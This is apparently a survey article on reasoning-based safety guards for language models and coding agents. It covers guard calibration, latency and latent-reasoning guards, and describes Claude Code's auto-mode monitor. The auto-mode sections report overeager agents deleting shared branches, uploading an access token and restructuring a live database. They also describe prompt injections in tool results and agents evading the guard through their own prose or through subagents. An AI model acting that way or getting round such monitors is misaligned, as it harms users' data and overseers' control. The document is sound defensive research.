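| Setting | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 7,690 | about 151,000 | 5% |
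| Reasoning, 1% limit | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12% |
| No reasoning, 1% limit | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |

Tightening the threshold of the reasoning guard removes 93% of its false alarms, but also 82% of its correct alarms. With reasoning off, the guard catches nearly three times as many unsafe prompts for the same number of false alarms.

These figures are averages over the test sets, and each test set has its own threshold. A real service must choose one threshold for all its traffic without knowing which prompts are safe, so its results would differ.

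Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models that they prompted to act as guards but did not fine-tune. With reasoning, all eight had lower average recall at the 1% limit. Accuracy rose for six, usually by less than three percentage points, and fell for two. The table compares the fine-tuned guard with three of these models, all of which reason by default.

| Model | Accuracy with / without reasoning | Recall at the 1% limit, with / without |
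|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% |

The exact figures depend on the prompt. When Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence in a separate test, its recall at the 1% limit was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

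Reasoning raised recall on some data sets. K2-Think caught 40.9% of unsafe prompts in the Aegis test set with reasoning and 28.4% without. Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, in which the model checks whether a document supports an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. It wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to meet a strict limit on false alarms.

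### Is the gain in accuracy real?

The fine-tuned guard's higher accuracy with reasoning may come largely from the choice of threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Averaged over the test sets, AUROC was 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without, so the guard ranked texts better when it did not reason.

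The mismatch between accuracy and AUROC is clearest on OpenAI's test set. The guard was 66.6% accurate without reasoning and 81.4% accurate with it, but its AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). The default threshold evidently suited the guard badly when reasoning was off, and a developer could probably recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing a different one.

Fine-tuning may have caused this problem. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was 80.0% accurate without reasoning, almost as accurate as the fine-tuned guard was with reasoning. The training examples all included reasoning, so the guard had not learned to give a verdict without it.

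Other work also casts doubt on whether reasoning reliably improves accuracy. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation under changing rules, reports that reasoning lowered the scores of both models in one experiment. DeepSeek-v3.1's F1, averaged over categories, fell from 0.57 to 0.47. *GMP* suggests that reasoning may have led the models to depart from the literal wording of the rules. NVIDIA's researchers had found the opposite effect on custom policies, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the rules.

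### Why the mistakes become so confident

Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning changes the score by stopping the reasoning after each token and calculating the score at that point. In one example from ToxicChat, the model initially gave a safe input a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average score over all false alarms also rose towards 100%, both in the fine-tuned guard and in models that were only prompted.

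Part of this climb comes from how the cases were chosen. A safe text counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, so the average leaves out the many texts whose scores started high and then fell. Without reasoning, a prompted Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. Reasoning can therefore reduce the number of false alarms while making the remaining ones more confident. A stricter threshold cannot remove those confident false alarms without also removing correct flags.

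The published rates for XSTest's responses imply that the fine-tuned guard, with reasoning and at the default threshold, caught 76 of 78 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 66 of 368 safe ones. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only three, so four safe responses that score at least as high as every harmful one are enough to reduce recall to zero. Recall with reasoning was zero at that limit, which means at least four safe responses must have scored that high. Without reasoning, the guard caught 61 of the 78 harmful responses at the same limit.

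Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on models that answer questions about images. The reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it, so the probability the model assigns to its answer mostly reflects whether the answer matches the reasoning, not whether it is correct. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the effect.

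Welch and colleagues tested this by blanking out the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. They measured how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. A guard's reasoning often contains an explicit verdict that a text is harmful or harmless, so reasoning probably also makes the verdict's probability a less reliable sign of whether the verdict is right.

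Mistakes in the labels could account for some of the confident false alarms. If more than 1% of the texts labelled safe are harmful, a guard that confidently flags them can reach the 1% limit on false alarms through correct verdicts alone. The recheck of GuardReasoner's apparent errors suggested that some of the original labels are wrong, and Chegini and colleagues used the original labels from some of the same test sets. Wrong labels may exaggerate the loss of recall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since both modes were scored against the same labels.

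### Later tests of other guards

Two studies from 2026 found similarly low recall. Na tested the published GuardReasoner 1B, which caught 10.1% of unsafe cases at a 1% false positive rate. Na's smaller model, which outputs only labels, caught 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture and original training, and Na did not report this measure for the pair of guards that differed only in reasoning, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

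*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines GuardReasoner-VL 3B, a later version for text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and at the 1% limit it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard without reasoning gave more useful scores, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points. This guard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases but 5.5% on the half where it was most confident. An operator could send the other half to a slower guard or a person, but GuardReasoner-VL's scores give little basis for choosing which cases to send.

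These three studies are less independent than they look because their reasoning guards, including the one Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned, were all trained on data from GuardReasoner or its successor. None of the studies tested gpt-oss-safeguard or NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which were trained in other ways.

Turning reasoning off does not guarantee a useful score, because guards that do not reason can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that guards make with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in that comparison, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the study's own guard, which scores how well a text fits each label.

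### What helps, and how much

Of the remedies Chegini and colleagues tried, averaging the scores from the two modes worked best. If two texts both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.80 and 0.30 without it, their averages are 0.895 and 0.645, so a threshold can separate them again. On the Covid-19 questions, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit to 79.2%, higher than with either mode alone.

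Chegini and colleagues present averaging mainly as a remedy for hallucination detection, but their appendix also gives safety results for five prompted models.

| Recall at the 1% limit | Reasoning | No reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
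| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

On safety, averaging gave about the same recall as leaving reasoning off. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the better mode's, or above it. The operator gets the benefits of both modes but has to wait for the reasoning every time. Chegini and colleagues did not report averaging for the fine-tuned guard, where the two modes differed much more than in most of these models.

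They also tried telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty met a minimum threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With a 90% threshold and reasoning on, recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. This instruction is easy to add, but across the data sets the models still did better with reasoning off.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using the probability of the verdict word. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% for the probability. On several data sets, recall was zero. Chegini and colleagues think the stated numbers are too coarse. If a model gives a score of 95 to 2% of the safe texts and never gives a higher one, no threshold can meet a 1% limit and still flag anything.

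Reasoning improved stated confidence in this test, but more reasoning may not keep improving it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that, for some models and problems, stated confidence becomes too high once reasoning passes a certain length.

Another option is to run the guard several times and count how often it says "unsafe". Chegini and colleagues calculated each score after a single piece of reasoning, which can hide the guard's uncertainty. The overall probability is an average over every piece of reasoning r that the guard might write:

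P(unsafe | text) = Σᵣ P(r | text) × P(unsafe | text, r)

If the guard's reasoning would lead to a verdict of "harmful" in six runs out of ten, the overall probability is about 0.6, even though each run ends with a score near 0 or 1.

Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers often remained a good guide to correctness. On visual mathematics questions, reasoning raised the score for agreement on their scale from 0.345 to 0.684, while lowering the score for the answer's probability from 0.432 to 0.219. But on identifying pet breeds, a simple labelling task more like a guard's, reasoning lowered the score for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264.

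*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Two Qwen3 models answered mathematics, science and general knowledge questions eight times each, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on four-option science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%. This measure does not transfer directly to a guard with only two options, because its wrong verdicts always match, but running a guard several times does not help if it makes the same mistake each time.

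A reasoning guard may well repeat its false alarms from run to run, since GuardReasoner's verdict rarely changed when Na had it write new reasoning. The guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. If its verdicts are as stable, it would repeat most of those false alarms in every run, and voting across runs could not reduce the rate to 1% without also discarding the correct flags.

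## 2026: Making reasoning guards fast enough to use

Running a guard several times multiplies its delay, and reasoning guards are slow even when they run once. In 2026, several teams tried to train guards on written reasoning without making them write out any reasoning once deployed.

### Where the delay comes from

A language model can process all its input tokens together in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it writes. A guard that gives its verdict directly therefore needs only a few passes, while one that first writes 300 tokens of reasoning needs about 300.

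*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) timed three 8-billion-parameter guards on the same type of processor. The last column of the table shows the calculated total delay for an agent that makes 200 tool calls, with one check before each call.

| Guard | Tokens written per check | Time per check | Delay over 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (no reasoning) | 3.7 | 0.11 s | 22 s |
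| CoLaGuard (unwritten reasoning) | 12.9 | 0.34 s | 68 s |
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 289.4 | 4.41 s | 14 min 42 s |

The web agent that Wen and colleagues used to test PolicyGuard-4B took nearly three seconds per step, so 200 steps would take about ten minutes. Llama Guard 3 would add about 4% to that time, and GuardReasoner would more than double it. The real delays would probably be longer, because Sai and colleagues timed the guards on chatbot prompts and responses, which are usually much shorter than an agent's trajectory.

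The delay is shorter when the guard writes less or the agent makes fewer calls. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens per check and takes 0.60 seconds. On AgentDojo, where the agent made only 4.2 calls per task, the guard added 2.5 seconds to each task, or 7% of the total time.

Guards that call a language model several times are slower still. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guards for agents that control robots in a simulator. A guard that only matched fixed rules added almost no delay per task, and guards that made one model call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Three guards that made several calls or reasoned about every movement added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

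At the fast end, *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for commercial use that writes a single token, "allow" or "block". The guard took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, not counting network time. About 93% of its input is a fixed preamble, which a server can process once and reuse.

Published times can be misleading when they are averaged over a batch. Islam and colleagues gave ARBITER's time as 0.664 seconds per prompt. A later paper by the same team, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, reports the same figure for batches of 50 prompts, and 9.8 seconds for a single prompt. A batch of 50 took about 33 seconds in total, so no user would have received a verdict in 0.664 seconds. The batch figure is useful for estimating hardware costs, but the delay for an agent waiting to act is closer to the single-prompt figure.

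Attackers can also try to run up a reasoning guard's costs, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Shield to Target*.

### CoLaGuard: reasoning in the model's internal state

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents what it has read so far. It uses the hidden state to give every possible next token a probability, picks one, and feeds that token back in as its next input. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the hidden state back in instead of a token, so the intermediate steps never become text. Each latent step still takes one pass through the model, but a hidden state can carry much more information than a single token, so the model may need far fewer steps.

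CoLaGuard, which Sai and colleagues released in May 2026, always takes six latent steps before its verdict. They trained it in stages:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GuardReasoner's 127,000 examples, so that it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict.
2. They replaced the first written step of each example with a latent step, and trained the model to produce the remaining steps and the verdict.
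3. They added one more latent step in each further stage and removed one more written step, until there were six latent steps.
4. They deleted any written steps that remained. About a fifth of the examples had more than six.

The latent steps have no correct answers to train against, so training adjusts them only to make the text after them correct. Sai and colleagues replaced the written steps gradually because earlier work had found that removing all the written reasoning at once makes training unstable.

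They also had to deal with a mismatch. A language model learns to take tokens as input, and a hidden state looks different from a token's internal representation. CoLaGuard therefore mixes the two:

next input = 0.6 × hidden state + 0.4 × average of the likely next tokens

The average weights each token by its probability, so if "harmful" has a probability of 70% and "illegal" 30%, the mixture is 70% "harmful" and 30% "illegal". A small trained network then converts the mixture into a form the model can use. Without this mixing, the guard's F1 fell from 0.838 to 0.818.

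CoLaGuard was as accurate as GuardReasoner, both averaging 0.838 over ten tests of prompts and responses, but it was 12.9 times as fast and wrote 22.4 times fewer tokens. It was faster because it took fewer steps. Each token that GuardReasoner wrote beyond Llama Guard 3's output added about 15 milliseconds. If a latent step takes as long and the token count excludes latent steps, CoLaGuard should take 0.34 seconds, which is what Sai and colleagues measured.

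The comparison slightly favors CoLaGuard for two reasons. The version of GuardReasoner in these tests lacked the second stage of training, on hard cases, which had added 0.007 to its average in the original tests. Sai and colleagues also dropped refusal detection from CoLaGuard's training, so it has less to do than the original GuardReasoner.

It is less clear that the latent reasoning makes the guard more accurate. CoLaGuard beat Llama Guard 3 by 0.082, as Sai and colleagues point out, but the two were trained on different data. WildGuard, which doesn't reason and was trained on one of CoLaGuard's four data sources, averaged 0.825 on the same tests, only 0.013 behind CoLaGuard. Na had also found that a small model trained on GuardReasoner's verdicts alone did as well as one trained on its reasoning. The most informative comparison would have been with an 8B guard trained on the same verdicts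 without reasoning.

Sai and colleagues tested the trained guard with fewer latent steps. Its F1 fell steadily from 0.838 with all six steps to 0.809 with none. The guard therefore depends on these steps, though part of the drop may occur because it was trained with six.

F1 also can't show whether CoLaGuard avoids the very confident false alarms that Chegini and colleagues found in guards that write out their reasoning. CoLaGuard might, because it doesn't write a conclusion before giving its verdict, but testing this would require measuring recall at a low false positive rate. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaGuard may also have inherited biases from the written reasoning it learned from, and that these are harder to detect with no text to inspect.

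### LR-Guard: all the reasoning in one pass

CoLaGuard still takes its latent steps one after another. LR-Guard, which the ARBITER team released in October 2026, performs all of its latent steps in the same pass that reads the prompt. It adds 32 special tokens to the end of the prompt. Eight represent the argument that the prompt is safe, eight the argument that it is unsafe, and 16 the comparison between the two. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones, so the comparison can use both arguments.

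LR-Guard learns from the correct labels and from ARBITER, its teacher. It is trained to make its internal activity at each group of special tokens resemble ARBITER's activity while writing the matching part of its reasoning. When ARBITER gets an example wrong, training ignores ARBITER's comparison and verdict and gives its two cases a quarter of their usual weight. This keeps LR-Guard from copying many of ARBITER's mistakes.

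| | One prompt at a time | Time per prompt in batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 9.82 s | 0.664 s |
| LR-Guard | 0.51 s | 0.061 s |
| LR-Guard, naming only the winning case | 0.07 s | 0.025 s |
| LR-Guard, with a rebuilt explanation | 2.80 s | 0.145 s |

LR-Guard is 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts and 10.9 times as fast in batches. It spends most of its half second writing the final label and copying out the unsafe phrases. An operator who needs only a verdict could stop it after 0.07 seconds.

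These ratios are more useful than the times. ARBITER's reasoning is limited to fewer than 100 tokens, yet it took more than twice as long as GuardReasoner took to write 289 tokens on the same type of processor. The software that ran the models probably explains much of that difference. Other latent guards are reportedly about 9 to 13 times as fast as their own reasoning versions.

LR-Guard was as accurate as ARBITER overall. Its F1 averaged 0.869 on test prompts from the data sets its three versions were trained on, against 0.862 for ARBITER. On the other data sets, LR-Guard averaged 0.763 and ARBITER 0.764. Like ARBITER, LR-Guard is weak on unfamiliar definitions of harm. The version trained on WildGuard wrongly flagged 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 40% of those in Aegis 2.0.

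### What a rebuilt explanation proves

When an operator asks for an explanation, a separate set of trained weights generates the text from the internal activity that LR-Guard stored while judging the prompt. This happens after the verdict, so the text does not affect it.

Training rewards explanations that match what ARBITER wrote about the same prompt. The explanation therefore predicts what ARBITER would have said, which may not be why LR-Guard reached its verdict. The stored activity also covers the prompt, so the model could write a plausible explanation from the prompt and make little use of the special tokens.

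One person compared 100 rebuilt explanations with ARBITER's originals. The safe case kept its meaning in 89 of them, the unsafe case in 95 and the comparison in 84, but all three kept their meaning in only 72. The rebuilt comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85 of the 100 explanations. In the other 15, an operator would have read an argument that did not support the guard's decision.

There is better evidence that the special tokens affect the verdict. The team replaced the internal activity at all 32 tokens with activity from a different prompt of similar length. LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer when the other prompt had the opposite label, and slightly more confident on average when it had the same label.

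This shows that the tokens carry information the guard uses, but that information could be as simple as "this looks unsafe", without the specific arguments in the rebuilt text. A more direct test would change one argument in the internal activity and check whether both the explanation and the verdict change to match. Until such a test succeeds, operators can use a rebuilt explanation as a hint about what to investigate, but not as a record of why the guard blocked something.

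### DreamGuard: predicting where a task is heading

DreamGuard, released in August 2026, writes no text. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed it for tasks in which each action looks harmless but the sequence is harmful. In their example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. A guard could notice the danger by rereading the whole trajectory before every action, but it would slow down as the task went on.

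DreamGuard instead keeps a summary of the task that always has the same size. It is a world model, meaning a model that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Before each action, it works as follows:

1. A language model converts the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small network uses these to update the summary and predict what it will look like after the action.
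3. From the predicted summary, DreamGuard calculates a hazard score for the action itself and a future-risk score for the direction of the task.
4. It blocks the action if the hazard score is too high. It puts the action on hold if the hazard score and the recent future-risk scores are too high when combined.

To train the future-risk score, Lin and colleagues gave the steps before a harmful action a target that depends on d, the number of steps left until that action:

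target = e^(−(d − 1) ÷ 1.5), for d from 1 to 3

The target is 1 for the step just before the harmful action, 0.51 for the step before that, and 0.26 for the step three before the action. Earlier steps and all steps in harmless tasks get 0. If the agent in the example created the public link right after moving the file, moving the file would get a target of 1 and finding it would get 0.51.

Lin and colleagues ran a live test on 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless, with GPT-5.1 as the agent. The safety rate is the share of unsafe cases in which the agent or the guard prevented the harm. The utility rate is the share of harmless cases in which the agent still did its job.

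| Guard | Harm prevented (of 48 unsafe cases) | Job done (of 52 harmless cases) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 24 | 42 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| None | 9 | 49 |

DreamGuard did best, with a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%. But it prevented harm in only three more cases than TS-Guard, too few to show that it is safer. The gain in speed is much clearer. DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per call, or five seconds over 200 calls, while the figures in *StepGuard* imply that TS-Guard takes about 0.92 seconds per call, or three minutes in total.

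The guard may disrupt useful work more on other tasks than it did in the live test. For that test, Lin and colleagues set the threshold for holding actions using a target false-alarm level of 0.6, which by their definition allows up to 60% of safe tasks in the calibration data to trigger a hold. Surprisingly, the agent lost only two of its 49 successful harmless cases under that setting.

DreamGuard's results on recorded trajectories also varied. On SafetyDrift, the data set Lin and colleagues used for training, it caught 96.3% of unsafe test trajectories and wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages would match a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories, with one mistake in each group. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard wrongly flagged 9.8% of safe trajectories on ASSE-Security, 13.6% on Agent Security Bench and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

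Keeping a running summary of the task reduced DreamGuard's false positives. When Lin and colleagues removed the summary, the false positive rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 73.7%. When they scored the current summary instead of the predicted one, it rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. But DreamGuard outputs only scores, so it gives operators even less information than LR-Guard does about why it held an action.

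### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Each of these teams tested its own guard. Artificial Analysis published a broader comparison of 15 guards and general-purpose models around June 2026. It made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the 15 models, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It also published its prompts, so others can check whether they favoured any model.

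Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. Artificial Analysis ranked the models by their average F1 on the three sets and reported recall and specificity separately. Each set counts equally, so one of XSTest's 450 prompts affects the ranking about 11 times as much as one of ToxicChat's 5,083.

After 20 unrecorded warm-up requests, Artificial Analysis measured latency by timing 450 prompts one at a time, which avoids the batch problem in ARBITER's published time. It ran every model on similar NVIDIA processors except OpenAI's moderation service, which it had to reach over the internet, so that service's time also depends on the connection and on OpenAI's servers.

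Artificial Analysis concluded that no guard is best for every product, since some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. It suggests using latency mainly to choose between guards that are accurate enough, though a strict time limit or heavy traffic can rule out the most accurate guard. Reasoning may not be worth the wait even for custom policies. In the test results for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), one of the models compared, turning reasoning on changed the average score by less than 0.01 on each of two custom-policy tests.

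The comparison is a better guide for chatbots than for agents. It covers only users' prompts, not responses or tool calls, and the models that accept a written policy all received the same broad safety policy. A guard that does well on it could still misjudge a shell command or misapply a company's own rules. Artificial Analysis says future tests should cover long conversations, tool calls and policies supplied at run time.

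## 2026: Reasoning guards at work in coding agents

The guards in the previous section save time by not writing out their reasoning. Anthropic chose a simpler method for auto mode, a setting it released in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. A guard first gives a one-word verdict on each action it checks, and writes out its reasoning only if that verdict is to block.

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop reading them closely. Others turn the requests off and let the agent do anything. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for this second group.

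The guard concentrates on what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In examples from Anthropic's own offices, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

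### Which actions skip the check

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
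3. The guard checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode ignores advance approvals that are too broad. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that many of those rules covered all Python or Node commands. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

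The second tier could let an agent write a harmful script unchecked and then run it with a harmless-looking command. The guard is therefore instructed to judge what a command would do, including the contents of any script it runs. If the agent joins several commands, the guard treats them as one action.

### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The guard in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that read its policy at run time. One part of its prompt is fixed and explains how to interpret actions and instructions. Users can edit the other three parts, which list the systems they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the guard trusts only the project the agent is working on. It has more than twenty block rules in four groups.

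| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting the wrong things | running code from unknown sources, searching for usable passwords |
| Skipping review or affecting others | publishing straight to the main version of the code, changing jobs the agent did not create |

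The guard first looks for a block rule that matches the action, then for an exception, and finally for evidence that the user authorised the action. The exceptions cover routine work that would otherwise break a rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

Suppose a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent prepares to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The guard should block the command, because the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

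By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the guard should never approve, even at the user's request. It covers sending code or passwords to outside destinations, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### What the guard doesn't read

The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and the results that tools return.

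Anthropic removed the agent's prose because it could mislead the guard into allowing an action. For example, the agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion, or that it created the files it is about to delete. Removing tool results protects the guard from prompt injections. If a file contains an instruction for the agent to post its passwords to a website, the guard doesn't receive that instruction, but it can still block the agent's attempt to post them.

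When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the prose and tool results made the guard worse at catching overeager actions. A guard that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The guard can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this drawback to get better protection against injections. It later gave the guard selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

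The agent still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them first. If the detector finds a likely injection, it adds a warning for the agent but doesn't remove the text. An attacker therefore has to evade the detector or overcome its warning, and then get the agent to take an action that the guard, which hasn't read the injection, will accept.

An agent can also get around the guard by delegating work to another agent. A subagent treats the main agent's instructions as if a user had written them, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. The guard therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the guard reviews its actions and adds a warning to its results if something looks wrong.

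### What the two stages cost

The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the prompt with a different final instruction, which is to reason carefully. The second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the average cost of a check is

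cost = fast check + 0.085 × slow check

Anthropic does not publish the time each stage takes, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose the fast check took as long as Llama Guard 3 did in Sai and colleagues' test (0.11 seconds) and the slow one as long as GuardReasoner (4.41 seconds). The 8.5% of actions sent to the slow check would wait about 4.5 seconds and the rest 0.11, so the average would be 0.11 + 0.085 × 4.41, or about 0.48 seconds. Over 200 checks, the guard would add about a minute and a half, compared with nearly 15 minutes if it reasoned every time.

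The second stage also takes less compute than a fresh check, because the server can reuse most of its work on the prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers save compute in a similar way, and a guard with latent reasoning could reduce the compute needed for the slow check.

### The first results

Anthropic tested the guard on real actions by its employees' agents and on simulated attempts to steal data.

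| Test | Cases | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data theft missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had correctly flagged. It could not have reduced misses, because it only receives actions that the fast stage has flagged.

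The 17% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only 9 of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged the results of several runs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The guard would identify the risk but treat the request as permission. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than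 good.

These results do not show that the reasoning stage was necessary. Anthropic deliberately made the fast stage cautious, and could have reduced its false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking. It did not publish how many harmful actions the fast stage alone would miss if it also blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Chegini and colleagues' results at low false positive rates make that comparison worth running.

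### Living with false alarms

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% can disrupt long tasks. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions that the guard checks, and errors are independent, the guard has about a 55% chance of blocking at least one.

When the guard blocks an action, Claude Code lets the agent continue, giving it the reason and instructing it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user, or ends the task if no user is present.

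About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the guard is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a false alarm. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

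### August 2026: is the guard better than a person?

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. It published four tests in support, all of which it ran or commissioned. Anthropic mainly argues that the guard is safer than users who click through permission requests. Users by then approved 97% of these requests, but most are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look more closely at those.

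The first test compared the guard with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The guard judged the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
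|---|---|---|
| Guard blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Guard allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the guard caught 937 (89%). If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught only six more than the guard alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the guard's rate stayed the same.

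This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they have to approve many routine ones. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a real product might be more careful. The test also didn't measure how often the guard blocked harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% is based on far fewer independent cases than 1,053.

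The second test used real sessions from May and June 2026. The users had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the sessions for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

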